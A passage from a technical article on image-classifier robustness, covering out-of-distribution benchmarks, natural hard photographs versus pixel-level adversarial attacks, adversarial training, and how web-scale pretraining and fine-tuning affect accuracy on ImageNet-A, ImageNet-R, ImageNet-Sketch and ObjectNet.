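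The near group is also contaminated. Bitterwolf and colleagues found known objects in 41.6 percent of their sample from SSB-hard, about twice the share in ImageNet-O. OpenOOD avoids ImageNet-O's selection problem, but its greater contamination makes all the methods look worse than they are.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether methods mistake an unfamiliar style for an unfamiliar class. They added ImageNet-R, artificially corrupted photographs and ImageNetV2 to the known images. For most methods, AUROC in the near group fell by more than 10 points. The methods' scores respond to unfamiliar styles as well as unfamiliar classes, so they can wrongly flag a cartoon dog as unknown even when "dog" is one of the network's classes.

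### Unknown objects close to known classes in 2026

Researchers still use these test sets. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes ImageNet-O as a valuable benchmark, and *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) uses NINCO and SSB-hard.

The harder test by Rozumnyi and colleagues, Fi-ImageNet-1k, comes from ImageNet's labelling mistakes. They started with 2,597 validation photographs that annotators working with Volkov and colleagues had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes. Two annotators examined each photograph using a description by GPT-5.4 and a reverse image search, and a third joined when they disagreed. The annotators found an object from one of those classes in 962 photographs and couldn't settle on a label for 980. The other 655 became the test set. One shows a Denison barb,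 a fish that ImageNet had labelled "electric ray".

Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 detection methods on each network. The table gives the FPR95 of the best method for each network and test set:

| Test set | ResNet-50 | EVA-02 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-O | 69.2% | 18.0% |
| NINCO | 59.4% | 16.9% |
| SSB-hard | 73.1% | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 80.2% | 65.0% |

These figures somewhat overstate performance, because they come from picking the best of 21 methods after seeing the results. Even so, a strong network now rejects most of ImageNet-O and NINCO but accepts nearly two-thirds of the images in the new test. The best result on Fi-ImageNet-1k was 51.2 percent, from SigLIP 2 with added names from WordNet and GPT.

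Fi-ImageNet-1k is a very demanding test because ImageNet's workers had accepted each of its photographs as an example of a known class, and more than half show a close relative of that class, such as another breed or species. A network that accepts one of these photographs is often repeating the workers' mistake. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often a network would accept an ordinary unknown object. NINCO's donuts and quesadillas are probably more representative of such objects.

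### What is unknown to a model trained on the web?

For a network trained only on ImageNet-1K, an unknown class is missing from its list of possible answers and, with some exceptions, from its training labels. With CLIP and similar models, a class can be missing from the list even though the model saw it in training. Their training data very probably included many captioned pictures of Tyrannosaurus, for example, so that class is unknown only in the sense that the user left its name off the list.

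Experiments with the objects' true names support this view. When Rozumnyi and colleagues gave SigLIP 2 the correct names of the objects in Fi-ImageNet-1k, its FPR95 fell to 6.0 percent, and the average for the eight models was 13.8 percent. With the correct names for comparison, the models could distinguish most of these objects from the known classes.

For these models, ImageNet-O mainly tests whether a method can tell that an object is not on a given list of categories. This is still useful, because a program that sorts photographs into 200 categories should set aside a picture that fits none of them, even if the model could name what it shows.

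Adding names works only if someone thinks of the right ones, and longer lists don't always help. The average FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k rose from about 59 percent with 20 close relatives for each known class to 60.9 percent with about 74, presumably because more of the known images matched one of the added names.

None of these test sets shows how a web-trained model responds to objects that are new to it. The objects they treat as unknown are mostly familiar species, foods and household items, which people have photographed and described online for years. Testing this would require objects that first appeared after the model's training data was collected, such as newly invented devices.

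## How do naturally hard images differ from perturbation attacks?

Most research on fooling classifiers concerns attacks, in which a program computes a change to an image's pixels that makes a model misclassify it. A norm-bounded attack keeps this change below a fixed size, often so small that people can't see it. The photographs in ImageNet-A and ObjectNet are unaltered. Training a network to resist pixel attacks does little to help it classify hard photographs.

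### Changing an image or choosing one

A threat model specifies what an adversary is able to do. In a norm-bounded attack, the adversary receives an image x with the correct label y and looks for the most harmful change δ. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, write this as

δ* = the δ that maximises L(x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

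The loss L rises as the model's confidence in the correct class falls. The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, and ε is the upper limit on that size. Under the maximum norm, the size is the largest change to any single colour value, so if ε is 4/255, the adversary can change each value by up to 4 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

Such small changes can matter because a network combines so many of them. Suppose, to simplify, that a network's score for "dragonfly" minus its score for "banana" is a weighted sum of the 150,528 colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1 and each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. If the adversary moves every value by 4/255 in the harmful direction, the difference falls by

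150,528 × 0.01 × 4/255 ≈ 23.6

Moving every value by the same amount in a random direction would typically change it by only

√150,528 × 0.01 × 4/255 ≈ 0.06

Random noise of this size is therefore nearly harmless. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but an adversary who has the network's weights can calculate whether raising or lowering each value is harmful, change the values slightly that way, and repeat.

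With natural images, the adversary can't change anything and can only choose from a pool P of labelled photographs:

(x*, y*) = the pair in P that maximises L(x, y)

The photographs in ImageNet-A were selected from those above a loss threshold, rather than by searching for the single worst one. Both filtering networks had to give the correct class a confidence p of at most 15 percent, which corresponds to a loss L = −ln(p) of at least −ln(0.15) ≈ 1.9.

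### What each adversary needs

An adversary who computes perturbations must have the model's weights, query the model many times, or hope that an attack on another model also works on this one. Choosing natural photographs requires only a pool of images, their correct labels and the model's predictions. Building ImageNet-A this way was slow, but finding a single mistake is easy. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the adversary submits ordinary images until the model makes an error. Against a network with 76 percent accuracy, this takes about four tries on average.

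Examples collected from Twitter show people fooling *Not Hotdog*, a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog. The pictures included a granola bar and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. The people who took them presumably had no special knowledge of machine learning.

A small enough perturbation leaves a picture looking the same to people, so the original label still applies. With a natural image, someone has to check the label, and a viewer can see anything odd about the picture. However, the norms usually used to measure the size of a perturbation are a poor guide to what people notice. Gilmer and colleagues point out that moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see but usually counts as a large change under these norms.

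A pixel attack also computes new changes for each model, whereas ImageNet-A is fixed and can miss mistakes peculiar to a newer model. Gavrikov and Keuper note that a model could overfit a fixed test set but not an ideal adaptive test. However, a model may appear robust to an attack only because the attack's search was poor. Gilmer and colleagues cite work showing that 18 proposed defences were less robust than their developers had reported. Accuracy on ImageNet-A avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a search.

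Natural images may fool a wider range of models than perturbation attacks do. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2018 study of 18 networks that found most norm-bounded examples computed for one model fooled only models of the same family. The photographs in their ImageNet-A dataset fooled every family they tested, including vision transformers. This comparison somewhat favours the photographs, because ImageNet-A's filter was strict, whereas an attack may stop at the first error.

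### Do real attackers need invisible changes?

Gilmer and colleagues, who were writing about security, sorted attackers by what they are free to submit and looked for a realistic example of each kind:

| What the attacker can submit | Example |
| --- | --- |
| A given image with changes that nobody can detect | None found |
| A given image with any changes that keep its content | Streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter |
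| Anything that looks like a real input | Wearing a disguise to get past a face-recognition camera and guards |
| Anything with the required content | Sending an advertisement past a spam filter |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises faces |

Attackers may prefer subtle changes, but in all these examples they could make a visible one if an invisible one failed. Viewers of an illegal stream, for instance, will tolerate odd cropping. Many papers on defences use the example of a stop sign altered slightly to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues reply that it would be easier to cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, and that cars must cope with missing signs anyway.

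They also argue that defences can make a system less secure in other ways. Many of the defences they reviewed raised the error rate on ordinary images, which makes the test set attack easier. They tested what was then the best defence for handwritten digits by changing only the background of each picture. The digits stayed legible, but the attack succeeded every time. Drawing a random line across the picture also fooled the system, typically within six tries.

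In their 2018 survey, they accepted that a realistic case for invisible changes might still emerge. Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term "adversarial examples", also rejected the idea that such examples must involve a small or imperceptible change. He preferred to define them as inputs an attacker has designed to cause a mistake.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with no norm bound on attacks. Defenders would submit a model that labels a picture "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. Attackers would have full access to the model and could submit any picture, including an unaltered photograph. An attack would succeed if all the human judges agreed that the picture clearly showed one of the two objects and the model labeled it as the other. The first defender whose model went 90 days without a single such error would win half the prize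 money. To rule out models that always abstain, the contest would require each model to correctly label at least 80 percent of a set of ordinary pictures.

The drawback is that people have to judge every attack, so Brown and colleagues limited each team to ten a day. Chen, Mao and colleagues later applied unrestricted attacks to ImageNet classifiers in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021).

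If ε is small enough, every image within the norm bound has the same label as the original, so a program can test a model on huge numbers of new images without needing judges. The bound also specifies exactly which images the model must get right. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge these advantages and explain that researchers originally intended the norm-bounded attack as a toy problem, hoping that its solutions would carry over to harder problems. They think the best solutions have not carried over.

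Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagrees with part of its argument. In a separate subsection, he argues that the number of errors matters less for security than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and use them against many models. Pixel attacks on undefended networks meet these conditions, which is a good reason to measure them. But a network that resists them won't necessarily do well on hard photographs.

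### Adversarial training and natural images

The usual defence is adversarial training. At each step, a program attacks the current training images and then adjusts the network to classify the attacked versions correctly. The network therefore learns to minimise

average over training images of [the largest L(x + δ, y) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε]

Hendrycks and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained this way got 1.68 percent of ImageNet-A right, compared with 2.17 percent for an ordinary one. The difference is only about 37 of the 7,500 photographs.

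The adversarially trained network (ε = 4/255) that Hendrycks and colleagues tested on renditions also did worse than an ordinary network, with an error rate of 68.6 percent compared with 63.9 percent. The gap between its error rates on renditions and ordinary photographs was smaller, but only because it misclassified 25.1 percent of the photographs, while the ordinary network misclassified 7.9 percent.

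Gavrikov and Keuper's comparison of 48 ResNet-50s includes several networks trained the same way except for the value of ε. Their attack was weak, changing each colour value by at most half a step on the 0–255 scale. All figures in the table are accuracies.

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet under attack | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same procedure without attacks | 75.81% | 18.88% | 1.85% | 35.76% |
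| Attacks up to 1/255 | 72.04% | 66.39% | 2.20% | 40.96% |
| Attacks up to 4/255 | 63.87% | 61.22% | 2.29% | 38.92% |
| Attacks up to 8/255 | 54.53% | 52.57% | 2.11% | 34.84% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix, no attacks | 75.80% | 40.40% | 3.85% | 46.79% |
| Modern training recipe, no attacks | 80.34% | 39.90% | 16.73% | 41.62% |

Adversarial training more than tripled accuracy under attack in the 1/255 and 4/255 rows but made almost no difference on ImageNet-A, where none of the adversarially trained networks exceeded 2.4 percent accuracy. The slight drop that Hendrycks and colleagues found therefore matters less than the lack of any real gain in either study.

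The evidence on renditions is more mixed. Gavrikov and Keuper's network trained with ε = 4/255 did about 3 points better than their network trained without attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues used a different adversarially trained network, which did almost 5 points worse than their baseline on renditions and was also much less accurate on ordinary photographs. A moderate amount of adversarial training can apparently help with renditions, perhaps because it makes a network rely less on texture. Training with ε = 1/255 raised shape bias from 21 to 45 percent. Fine detail may be more useful in hard photographs than in renditions, which would fit Gavrikov and Keuper's finding that only strongly texture-biased networks did noticeably better on ImageNet-A.

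The two kinds of robustness are different, but they can improve together. The modern recipe improved accuracy on all four tests without using attacks in training. Hendrycks and colleagues also note that larger networks do better both under pixel attack and on ImageNet-A. Across all 48 networks, however, accuracy under attack was uncorrelated with accuracy on most of the other tests.

Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends partly on how often attackers appear. Compared with training without attacks, using ε = 1/255 costs 3.77 points on ordinary photographs and gains 47.51 points under this attack. If attackers submit a share s of all images, the adversarially trained network gets more right overall when

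47.51 × s > 3.77 × (1 − s)

which means that s must be above about 7.4 percent. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar calculation for another defence, which was worth using if attackers were present at least 7.1 percent of the time. Neither calculation includes unusual photographs, which an owner might meet far more often than pixel attacks.

### Robust versions of CLIP

CLIP does far better than older networks on hard photographs and renditions, but small computed changes to an image can still fool it. Researchers have therefore made "robust CLIP" models by training CLIP further on attacked images. One method, FARE, trains the image encoder to give an attacked image nearly the same vector as the original encoder gives the unaltered image.

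Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, tested 22 models, including three of OpenAI's CLIP models and six robust ones. Robust CLIP was about as accurate as standard CLIP on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but it did worse on ImageNet-A (34.17 percent) and RTA-100 (31.6 percent). RTA-100 contains 1,000 photographs of objects with a misleading word attached, such as on a handwritten sticker. Taesiri and colleagues had earlier measured 71.28 percent on ImageNet-A for one large standard CLIP model. The two studies may have used models of different sizes, so the exact difference is uncertain.

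Jia and colleagues conclude that further training on attacked images can make CLIP more vulnerable to naturally hard ones. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A was already near zero, so adversarial training could hardly lower it. CLIP recognises most of these photographs, so its accuracy can fall much further. The audit didn't include norm-bounded attacks, so it doesn't measure how much protection the robust models gained against them.

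SigLIP 2 was the most robust overall. Jia and colleagues suggest that more varied or better-chosen training data may explain its lead. Their heatmaps of cluttered ImageNet-A photographs are consistent with this, since SigLIP 2's were concentrated on the object while those for CLIP and robust CLIP were more diffuse. They didn't vary the training data, so the explanation is untested.

### The theory of non-robust features

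Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that tiny changes can fool a network because photographs contain faint patterns that people can't interpret but that do help predict the class. A network trained only for accuracy will use these patterns, and an attacker can change them without visibly changing the picture.

Their definitions cover a task with two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. A feature f turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They define

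usefulness = average of y · f(x)

robust usefulness = average of [the smallest y · f(x + δ) over all allowed δ]

A feature is useful but non-robust if its usefulness is positive and its robust usefulness is negative. Here are some invented figures for a classifier that separates cows (1) from camels (−1):

| Feature | Usefulness | Robust usefulness | Does it help with a cow on a beach? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
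| Horns | 0.5 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Grass rather than sand | 0.7 | 0.6 | No |
| Faint pixel pattern | 0.8 | −1.2 | Perhaps |

Ilyas and colleagues tested the theory by training a network on photographs whose labels looked wrong to a person. They slightly changed a photograph of a dog, for example, so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". They did this for a whole training set, choosing the target classes at random, so the visible objects were no help in predicting the labels. A new network trained on these photographs still classified unaltered ones well, so it must have learned something about real cats from the tiny changes.

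In another experiment, they used an adversarially trained network to build training pictures that contained mainly the features it relied on. For each photograph, they started from an unrelated one and adjusted it until the network's features for the two matched. A new network trained normally on these pictures was fairly robust to attack. When they built the pictures with an ordinary network, a network trained on those pictures was accurate but had almost no robustness. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on the training data. The theory also explains why perturbations made for one model can fool others, since networks trained on similar photographs are likely to pick up similar faint patterns.

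Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that every adversarial example relies on useful non-robust features, and they cite a way to construct examples that don't. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, they add that some of these features may be learnable only by certain network designs.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question how useful these features are. They built robust and non-robust versions of Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes, and trained networks on them with several methods. For each method, they divided the accuracy by what the same method achieved with the original pictures:

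| Training method | Robust pictures | Non-robust pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting labels | 88.0% | 64.5% |
| Matching altered copies of the same picture | 77.5% | 7.4% |
| Removing noise from pictures | 86.1% | 14.1% |

The non-robust features were useful mainly to networks that learned from labels, so Li and colleagues conclude that these features are shortcuts tied to that way of training. They extracted both the robust and non-robust features from networks trained on labels, which could have favoured that method, but the robust features still worked well with the other methods. They also found that attacks computed under one training method rarely fooled networks trained with another.

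The theory explains less about natural errors. Its broad idea, that networks use whatever predicts the label, applies equally to the grass behind cows. But its definition of "robust" covers only small changes in pixels. No tiny change can remove a field, so grass is a robust feature in this sense, even though it misleads a classifier when the cow is on a beach. Adversarial training discourages a network from using the faint pattern but not the grass. This could explain why such training hardly helps on ImageNet-A, where the background causes many of the mistakes.

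Networks trained to ignore faint patterns gained only half a percentage point in accuracy on ImageNet-A, which suggests that these patterns are not a major cause of natural errors. They might still contribute, for example if an unusual camera or poor light alters them.

### Pictures made by image generators

Generated pictures fall between computed perturbations and found photographs. An adversary can search for a prompt that makes an image generator produce pictures the classifier gets wrong. These pictures can show scenes that nobody has photographed, but they should look more like ordinary images than a photograph with arbitrary pixel changes does. ImageNet-D is a test set of this general kind, made with a diffusion model and filtered to keep pictures that fool several vision models.

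Jia and colleagues built a smaller set for ten kinds of animal. They started with 20 prompts per animal and improved them over eight rounds by recombining the most successful ones and occasionally changing a word. Each prompt's success rate was

success rate = misclassified pictures ÷ all pictures generated from the prompt

One prompt was "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day". To keep the animal recognisable, the search also favoured pictures that a CLIP model scored as similar to a plain description such as "a photo of a cat". CLIP models classified only 38.25 percent of the final pictures correctly, compared with the 10 percent expected from guessing among ten animals.

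Researchers can repeat the search for generated images that fool a classifier on each new model, as they can with a pixel attack. A person can see what is unusual about each picture, as with ImageNet-A, and the labels also need checking. The generator may draw a dog badly or leave it out, and an automatic similarity score won't catch every such case, so some of CLIP's apparent errors could be the generator's mistakes. Researchers could find out how many by measuring human accuracy on the same pictures, as they did for ImageNet-A.

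## How much of the gap has web-scale pretraining closed?

A standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K correctly classifies about 2 percent of the photographs in ImageNet-A and a little over a third of the renditions in ImageNet-R. The best image encoders of 2025, trained on billions of web images, correctly classify more than 90 percent of both. They are less accurate on sketches and on ObjectNet, and careless fine-tuning can undo most of the gain.

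### The first attempts with more data

Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many labelled photographs as ImageNet-1K, raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 2.17 to 11.41 percent but lowered its error on renditions by only about 1 percentage point. When Hendrycks and colleagues instead pretrained the network on Places365, a large collection of scene photographs, it reached only 1.56 percent on ImageNet-A. They concluded that better network designs offered larger gains than more labelled data.

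Much larger training collections soon improved these results. In 2019, Google researchers introduced Noisy Student, a method in which a network trained on ImageNet labels 300 million unlabelled photographs. A second network then learns from distorted versions of these photographs and ImageNet's, which are harder to classify. This second network scored 83.7 percent on ImageNet-A. Pretraining on a billion Instagram pictures also helped with renditions, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Instagram contains renditions.

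### Scores on the five test sets

The table shows how accuracy has changed since then. Taesiri and colleagues measured the first three models. The next five rows come from *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the PE encoder and compared it with earlier ones, including the model from *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025). The last row comes from *DINOv3* (2025). All figures are percentages.

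| Model | Year | Training data | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | ImageNet-1K | 75.8 | 0.2 | 35.4 | 22.9 | 36.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | 2020 | ImageNet-1K | 75.8 | 9.6 | 41.3 | 26.8 | 30.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 2021 | 400 million images with text | 75.0 | 71.3 | 87.7 | 58.2 | 66.3 |
| BASIC | 2021 | 6.6 billion images | 85.7 | 85.6 | 95.7 | 76.1 | 82.3 |
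| CoCa | 2022 | 4.8 billion images | 86.3 | 90.2 | 96.5 | 77.6 | 82.7 |
| EVA-CLIP-18B | 2024 | 2 billion images | 83.8 | 87.3 | 95.7 | 74.7 | 82.2 |
| SigLIP 2 (g) | 2025 | 10 billion images | 85.0 | 90.5 | 96.6 | 77.4 | 88.0 |
| PE (G) | 2025 | 5.4 billion images | 85.4 | 92.6 | 96.5 | 76.5 | 88.2 |
| DINOv3 (7B) | 2025 | Unlabelled images, then ImageNet-1K for the last layer | 88.4 | 86.9 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 79.0 |

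CLIP was slightly less accurate than the ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet photographs but about 2.5 times as accurate on renditions and sketches. ImageNet-A was filtered with ResNet-50s, so the ViT-B/32 is a better comparison there. It matched the ResNet-50 on ImageNet but scored 62 points lower than CLIP on ImageNet-A.

Progress since 2022 has been slow by comparison. CoCa, which Google never released, already scored above 90 percent on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. The best scores of 2025 are 2.4 points higher on ImageNet-A, almost the same on ImageNet-R and slightly lower on ImageNet-Sketch. The largest improvement is 5.5 points on ObjectNet, though a Google model with 21.7 billion parameters had already reached 87.6 percent there in 2023. Recent work has mostly brought high accuracy to smaller models that anyone can download, such as PE, which has 1.9 billion parameters.

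Accuracy on ImageNet itself has also levelled off. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 89.3 percent for a new encoder with a last layer trained on ImageNet, compared with 89.22 percent for PE. The difference is about 40 of the 50,000 validation photographs. MetaCLIP 2, which Meta trained on captions in many languages, had a zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet 0.8 points higher than its English-only counterpart. If that counterpart is the model Tschannen and colleagues list at 80.5 percent, MetaCLIP 2 scores about 81.3 percent, a few points below the best encoders of its year.

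### How close are these scores to the ceiling?

One way to judge the progress is to ask what share of the distance to human accuracy a model has covered:

share of gap closed = (new accuracy − old accuracy) ÷ (human accuracy − old accuracy)

On ObjectNet, the ResNet-50 scored 36.2 percent, which is 58.8 points below the rough human estimate of 95 percent. CLIP closed 30.1 points of that gap, or about half, and PE closed 88 percent. On ImageNet-A, measured from the ViT-B/32's score to a human accuracy of 90 percent, CLIP closed about 77 percent of the gap and PE closed all of it.

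Both human figures are rough, so PE's 2.6-point lead on ImageNet-A is too small to show that it recognises these photographs better than people do.

Wrong labels also make a further gain of a point or two on ImageNet-A hard to interpret. PE's answer differs from the official label on 7.4 percent of the images. *Hard or Mislabeled?* estimates the share of wrong labels at 4 percent using AI judges and 10 percent using a human check. If 4 percent are wrong, up to about half of PE's apparent errors could be correct answers. If 10 percent are wrong, a model that always identified the object correctly would score about 90 percent. PE scores higher than that, so either the true rate is below 10 percent or PE sometimes gives the same wrong answer as the label.

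On ordinary photographs, corrected labels remove most of the differences between strong models. *DINOv3* reports accuracy on the original ImageNet labels and on the corrected ones from *Are we done with ImageNet?*. PE led DINOv3 by 0.9 points on the original labels, but both scored 90.4 percent on the corrected ones. Franca, a weaker encoder trained on public data, trailed PE by 4.5 points on the original labels and by 1.2 on the corrected ones. The gap between Franca and PE is much larger on the hard photographs in ImageNet-A, where Franca scored 56.5 percent and PE 89.0 percent with the same method.

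ImageNet-R leaves very little room for improvement, since several models have scored between 95 and 97 percent since 2021. ImageNet-Sketch looks much harder, at about 77 percent, but its sketches cover all 1,000 classes, including many similar dog breeds. Even on ordinary photographs, PE gets only 85.4 percent right when choosing among the same 1,000 classes. Its accuracy is therefore about 9 points lower on sketches than on photographs, compared with 17 points for CLIP and 53 for the ResNet-50.

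### What the comparisons hold fixed

The models in the table differ in much more than their training data, and the tests sometimes differ too. ObjectNet scores usually cover only the 113 classes it shares with ImageNet, which makes the dataset look closer to solved than it is. When Bolya and colleagues used all 313 classes, PE's accuracy fell from 88.2 to 79.0 percent, and their smallest model's fell from 71.9 to 58.3 percent.

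Other details of the set-up can matter as much, so scores from two papers are safe to compare only when their set-ups match. Bolya and colleagues report 70.7 percent on ObjectNet for the original SigLIP model of size B/16. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reports 50.8 percent for a SigLIP model of the same size, even though the two groups' scores on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch agree to within 0.1 points. A different number of classes or a different way of cropping the photographs could explain the disagreement on ObjectNet.

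The wording of the class descriptions also helps zero-shot models. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) uses "This is a photo of a [class]" for ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, "This is an artistic rendering of [class]" for ImageNet-R, and "This is a sketch of a [class]" for ImageNet-Sketch. These descriptions specify the style of the pictures in advance, which is information an ordinary classifier such as a ResNet-50 can't use.

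Larger inputs and larger models both raise accuracy, and they do so more on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. Tschannen and colleagues tested SigLIP 2 at several sizes and resolutions:

| SigLIP 2 model | Parameters in the image encoder | Input width | ImageNet | ObjectNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B/16 | 86 million | 256 pixels | 79.1% | 74.5% |
| B/16 | 86 million | 512 pixels | 81.2% | 77.8% |
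| L/16 | 303 million | 256 pixels | 82.5% | 83.0% |
| L/16 | 303 million | 512 pixels | 83.5% | 84.6% |
| g/16 | 1 billion | 256 pixels | 84.5% | 87.1% |
| g/16 | 1 billion | 384 pixels | 85.0% | 88.0% |

At an input width of 256 pixels, the largest of these models scored 5.4 points higher than the smallest on ImageNet and 12.6 points higher on ObjectNet. Doubling the input width of the smallest model added 2.1 and 3.3 points. Small encoders also still misclassify many hard photographs. At 224 pixels, SigLIP 2's B/16 model scored 55.0 percent on ImageNet-A and PE's smallest model scored 62.4 percent.

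Making a model larger helps little without suitable data. *DINOv2* (2023) reports results for a very large vision transformer, ViT-H/14, trained only on ImageNet-1K using MAE. It scored 10.2 percent on ImageNet-A, 34.4 percent on ImageNet-R and 21.9 percent on ImageNet-Sketch, so it did no better than a ResNet-50 on renditions and sketches. DINOv2's small model, ViT-S/14, was trained on 142 million images and scored 33.5, 53.7 and 41.2 percent on the same three benchmarks. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data, because the training methods differ and the small model learned partly by imitating a larger one, but it makes size an unlikely explanation for most of CLIP's lead over the ResNet-50.

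The training procedure matters as well. Bolya and colleagues improved an ordinary CLIP recipe step by step while keeping the dataset of 2.3 billion image-text pairs and the total computation the same. Five of their changes, including larger batches and a final stage at higher resolution, together added 2.1 points on ImageNet. They added 5.0 points to an average over six test sets, one of which was ImageNet itself. The average gain on the other five was therefore

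(6 × 5.0 − 2.1) ÷ 5 ≈ 5.6 points

Cropping, flipping and recolouring the training images more heavily also added 2.4 points on ObjectNet alone. Later, a short round of extra training on 22 million captioned videos raised PE's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 91.2 to 92.6 percent, but raised its accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test, by only 0.2 points.

### What fine-tuning on ImageNet does

Many users train an encoder further on their own task instead of applying it zero-shot. Hwang and colleagues report results for models trained further on ImageNet itself. All the models in this table are ViT-B/16, so they don't differ in size. The ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-21K models used heavy data augmentation.

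| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-1K only | 79.2% | 15.0% | 38.0% | 28.0% | 33.0% |
| ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet-1K | 84.5% | 43.2% | 56.8% | 43.2% | 48.4% |
| CLIP's 400 million pairs, zero-shot | 64.4% | 44.4% | 73.5% | 44.3% | 50.5% |
| The same, then ImageNet-1K | 85.3% | 47.3% | 65.9% | 50.9% | 50.7% |
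| LAION-2B, zero-shot | 70.2% | 38.0% | 80.6% | 56.1% | 50.8% |
| LAION-2B, then ImageNet-1K | 85.5% | 41.5% | 68.8% | 55.4% | 51.1% |

Fine-tuning models pretrained on web images brought large gains on familiar photographs, but most of these gains did not carry over to other kinds of images. The model pretrained on LAION-2B, a public set of about 2 billion captioned web images, gained 15 points on ImageNet but almost nothing on ObjectNet, and it lost 12 points on renditions. The CLIP model gained 21 points on ImageNet and lost 8 on renditions, although it did better on sketches.

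The table also shows that, after fine-tuning, the LAION-2B model was 12 points better on renditions and sketches than the model pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which has only 14 million images. The LAION-2B model was slightly worse on ImageNet-A. For a network of this size, the extra web images helped far more with drawings and paintings than with hard photographs, perhaps because the web contains so many drawings and paintings.

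Even training only the last layer seems to lower accuracy on the other test sets. The DINOv3 comparison kept each encoder fixed and trained a new last layer on ImageNet-1K. With this layer, PE scored 89.3 percent on ImageNet, up from 85.4 percent zero-shot, but its accuracy fell on all four other sets, including from 88.2 to 80.2 percent on ObjectNet and from 96.5 to 92.2 percent on ImageNet-R. SigLIP 2 showed the same pattern. Different groups ran the zero-shot and last-layer tests, so part of the difference may come from the set-up.

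This affects how to read DINOv3's scores in the first table, since that model also used a last layer trained on ImageNet. When the two models were tested the same way, DINOv3 scored within about 2 points of PE on every set. DINOv3 learned its features without captions, so captions aren't necessary for high accuracy on these tests.

### When fine-tuning destroys the gains

Fine-tuning on a small dataset can do much more damage. Hwang and colleagues took eight test sets related to ImageNet, including all four of the shifted sets above, and fine-tuned each model on one of them at a time. (They included ObjectNet despite its ban on training.) They then measured the change in accuracy on the other seven:

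change = average over the other seven sets of (accuracy after − accuracy before)

They repeated this for each of the eight sets and averaged the results. A model pretrained on ImageNet-1K gained 1.3 points. The models pretrained on CLIP's data and on LAION-2B lost 38.0 and 38.1 points, which left them less accurate than the model trained without web data.

The unusual style of some of these sets doesn't explain the collapse. Fine-tuning the LAION-2B model on the 50,000 ordinary photographs of the ImageNet validation set lowered its accuracy from 41.5 to 12.6 percent on ImageNet-A and from 68.8 to 36.3 percent on ImageNet-R. But the same procedure raised the ImageNet-1K model's accuracy, to 23.3 percent on ImageNet-A and 40.9 percent on ImageNet-R.

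The loss grew with the amount of pretraining data. For CLIP ViT-B/32 models, it was 7.3 points after pretraining on 100 million LAION images, 23.8 points after 400 million and 33.0 points after 2 billion. The models with more pretraining also ended up with lower accuracy, so their higher starting accuracy can't fully explain their larger losses. In another test, Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned the same models to recognise 196 types of car. The ImageNet accuracy of the model pretrained on 2 billion images fell from 66.6 to 6.8 percent, while that of the model pretrained on 100 million fell from 52.5 to 43.9 percent.

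The fine-tuning settings explain much of the loss. Hwang and colleagues used a standard training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.001. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. With another algorithm, AdamW, and a learning rate of 0.00001, the LAION-2B model lost 4.8 points instead of 38.1. The two web-trained models still did worst, so the warning about large pretraining sets still holds, but a careful user should not expect a loss of 38 points. The size of the fine-tuning dataset also matters. Fine-tuning a LAION-2B model on smaller parts of ImageNet did more damage, and changing the learning rate or the length of training didn't prevent it.

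### Averaging the weights

A simple remedy is to mix the network from before fine-tuning with the one from after it. Wortsman and colleagues proposed this in 2021 under the name WiSE-FT. If θ₀ stands for all the weights of the pretrained network and θ₁ for those of the fine-tuned one, the mixed network has the weights

θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

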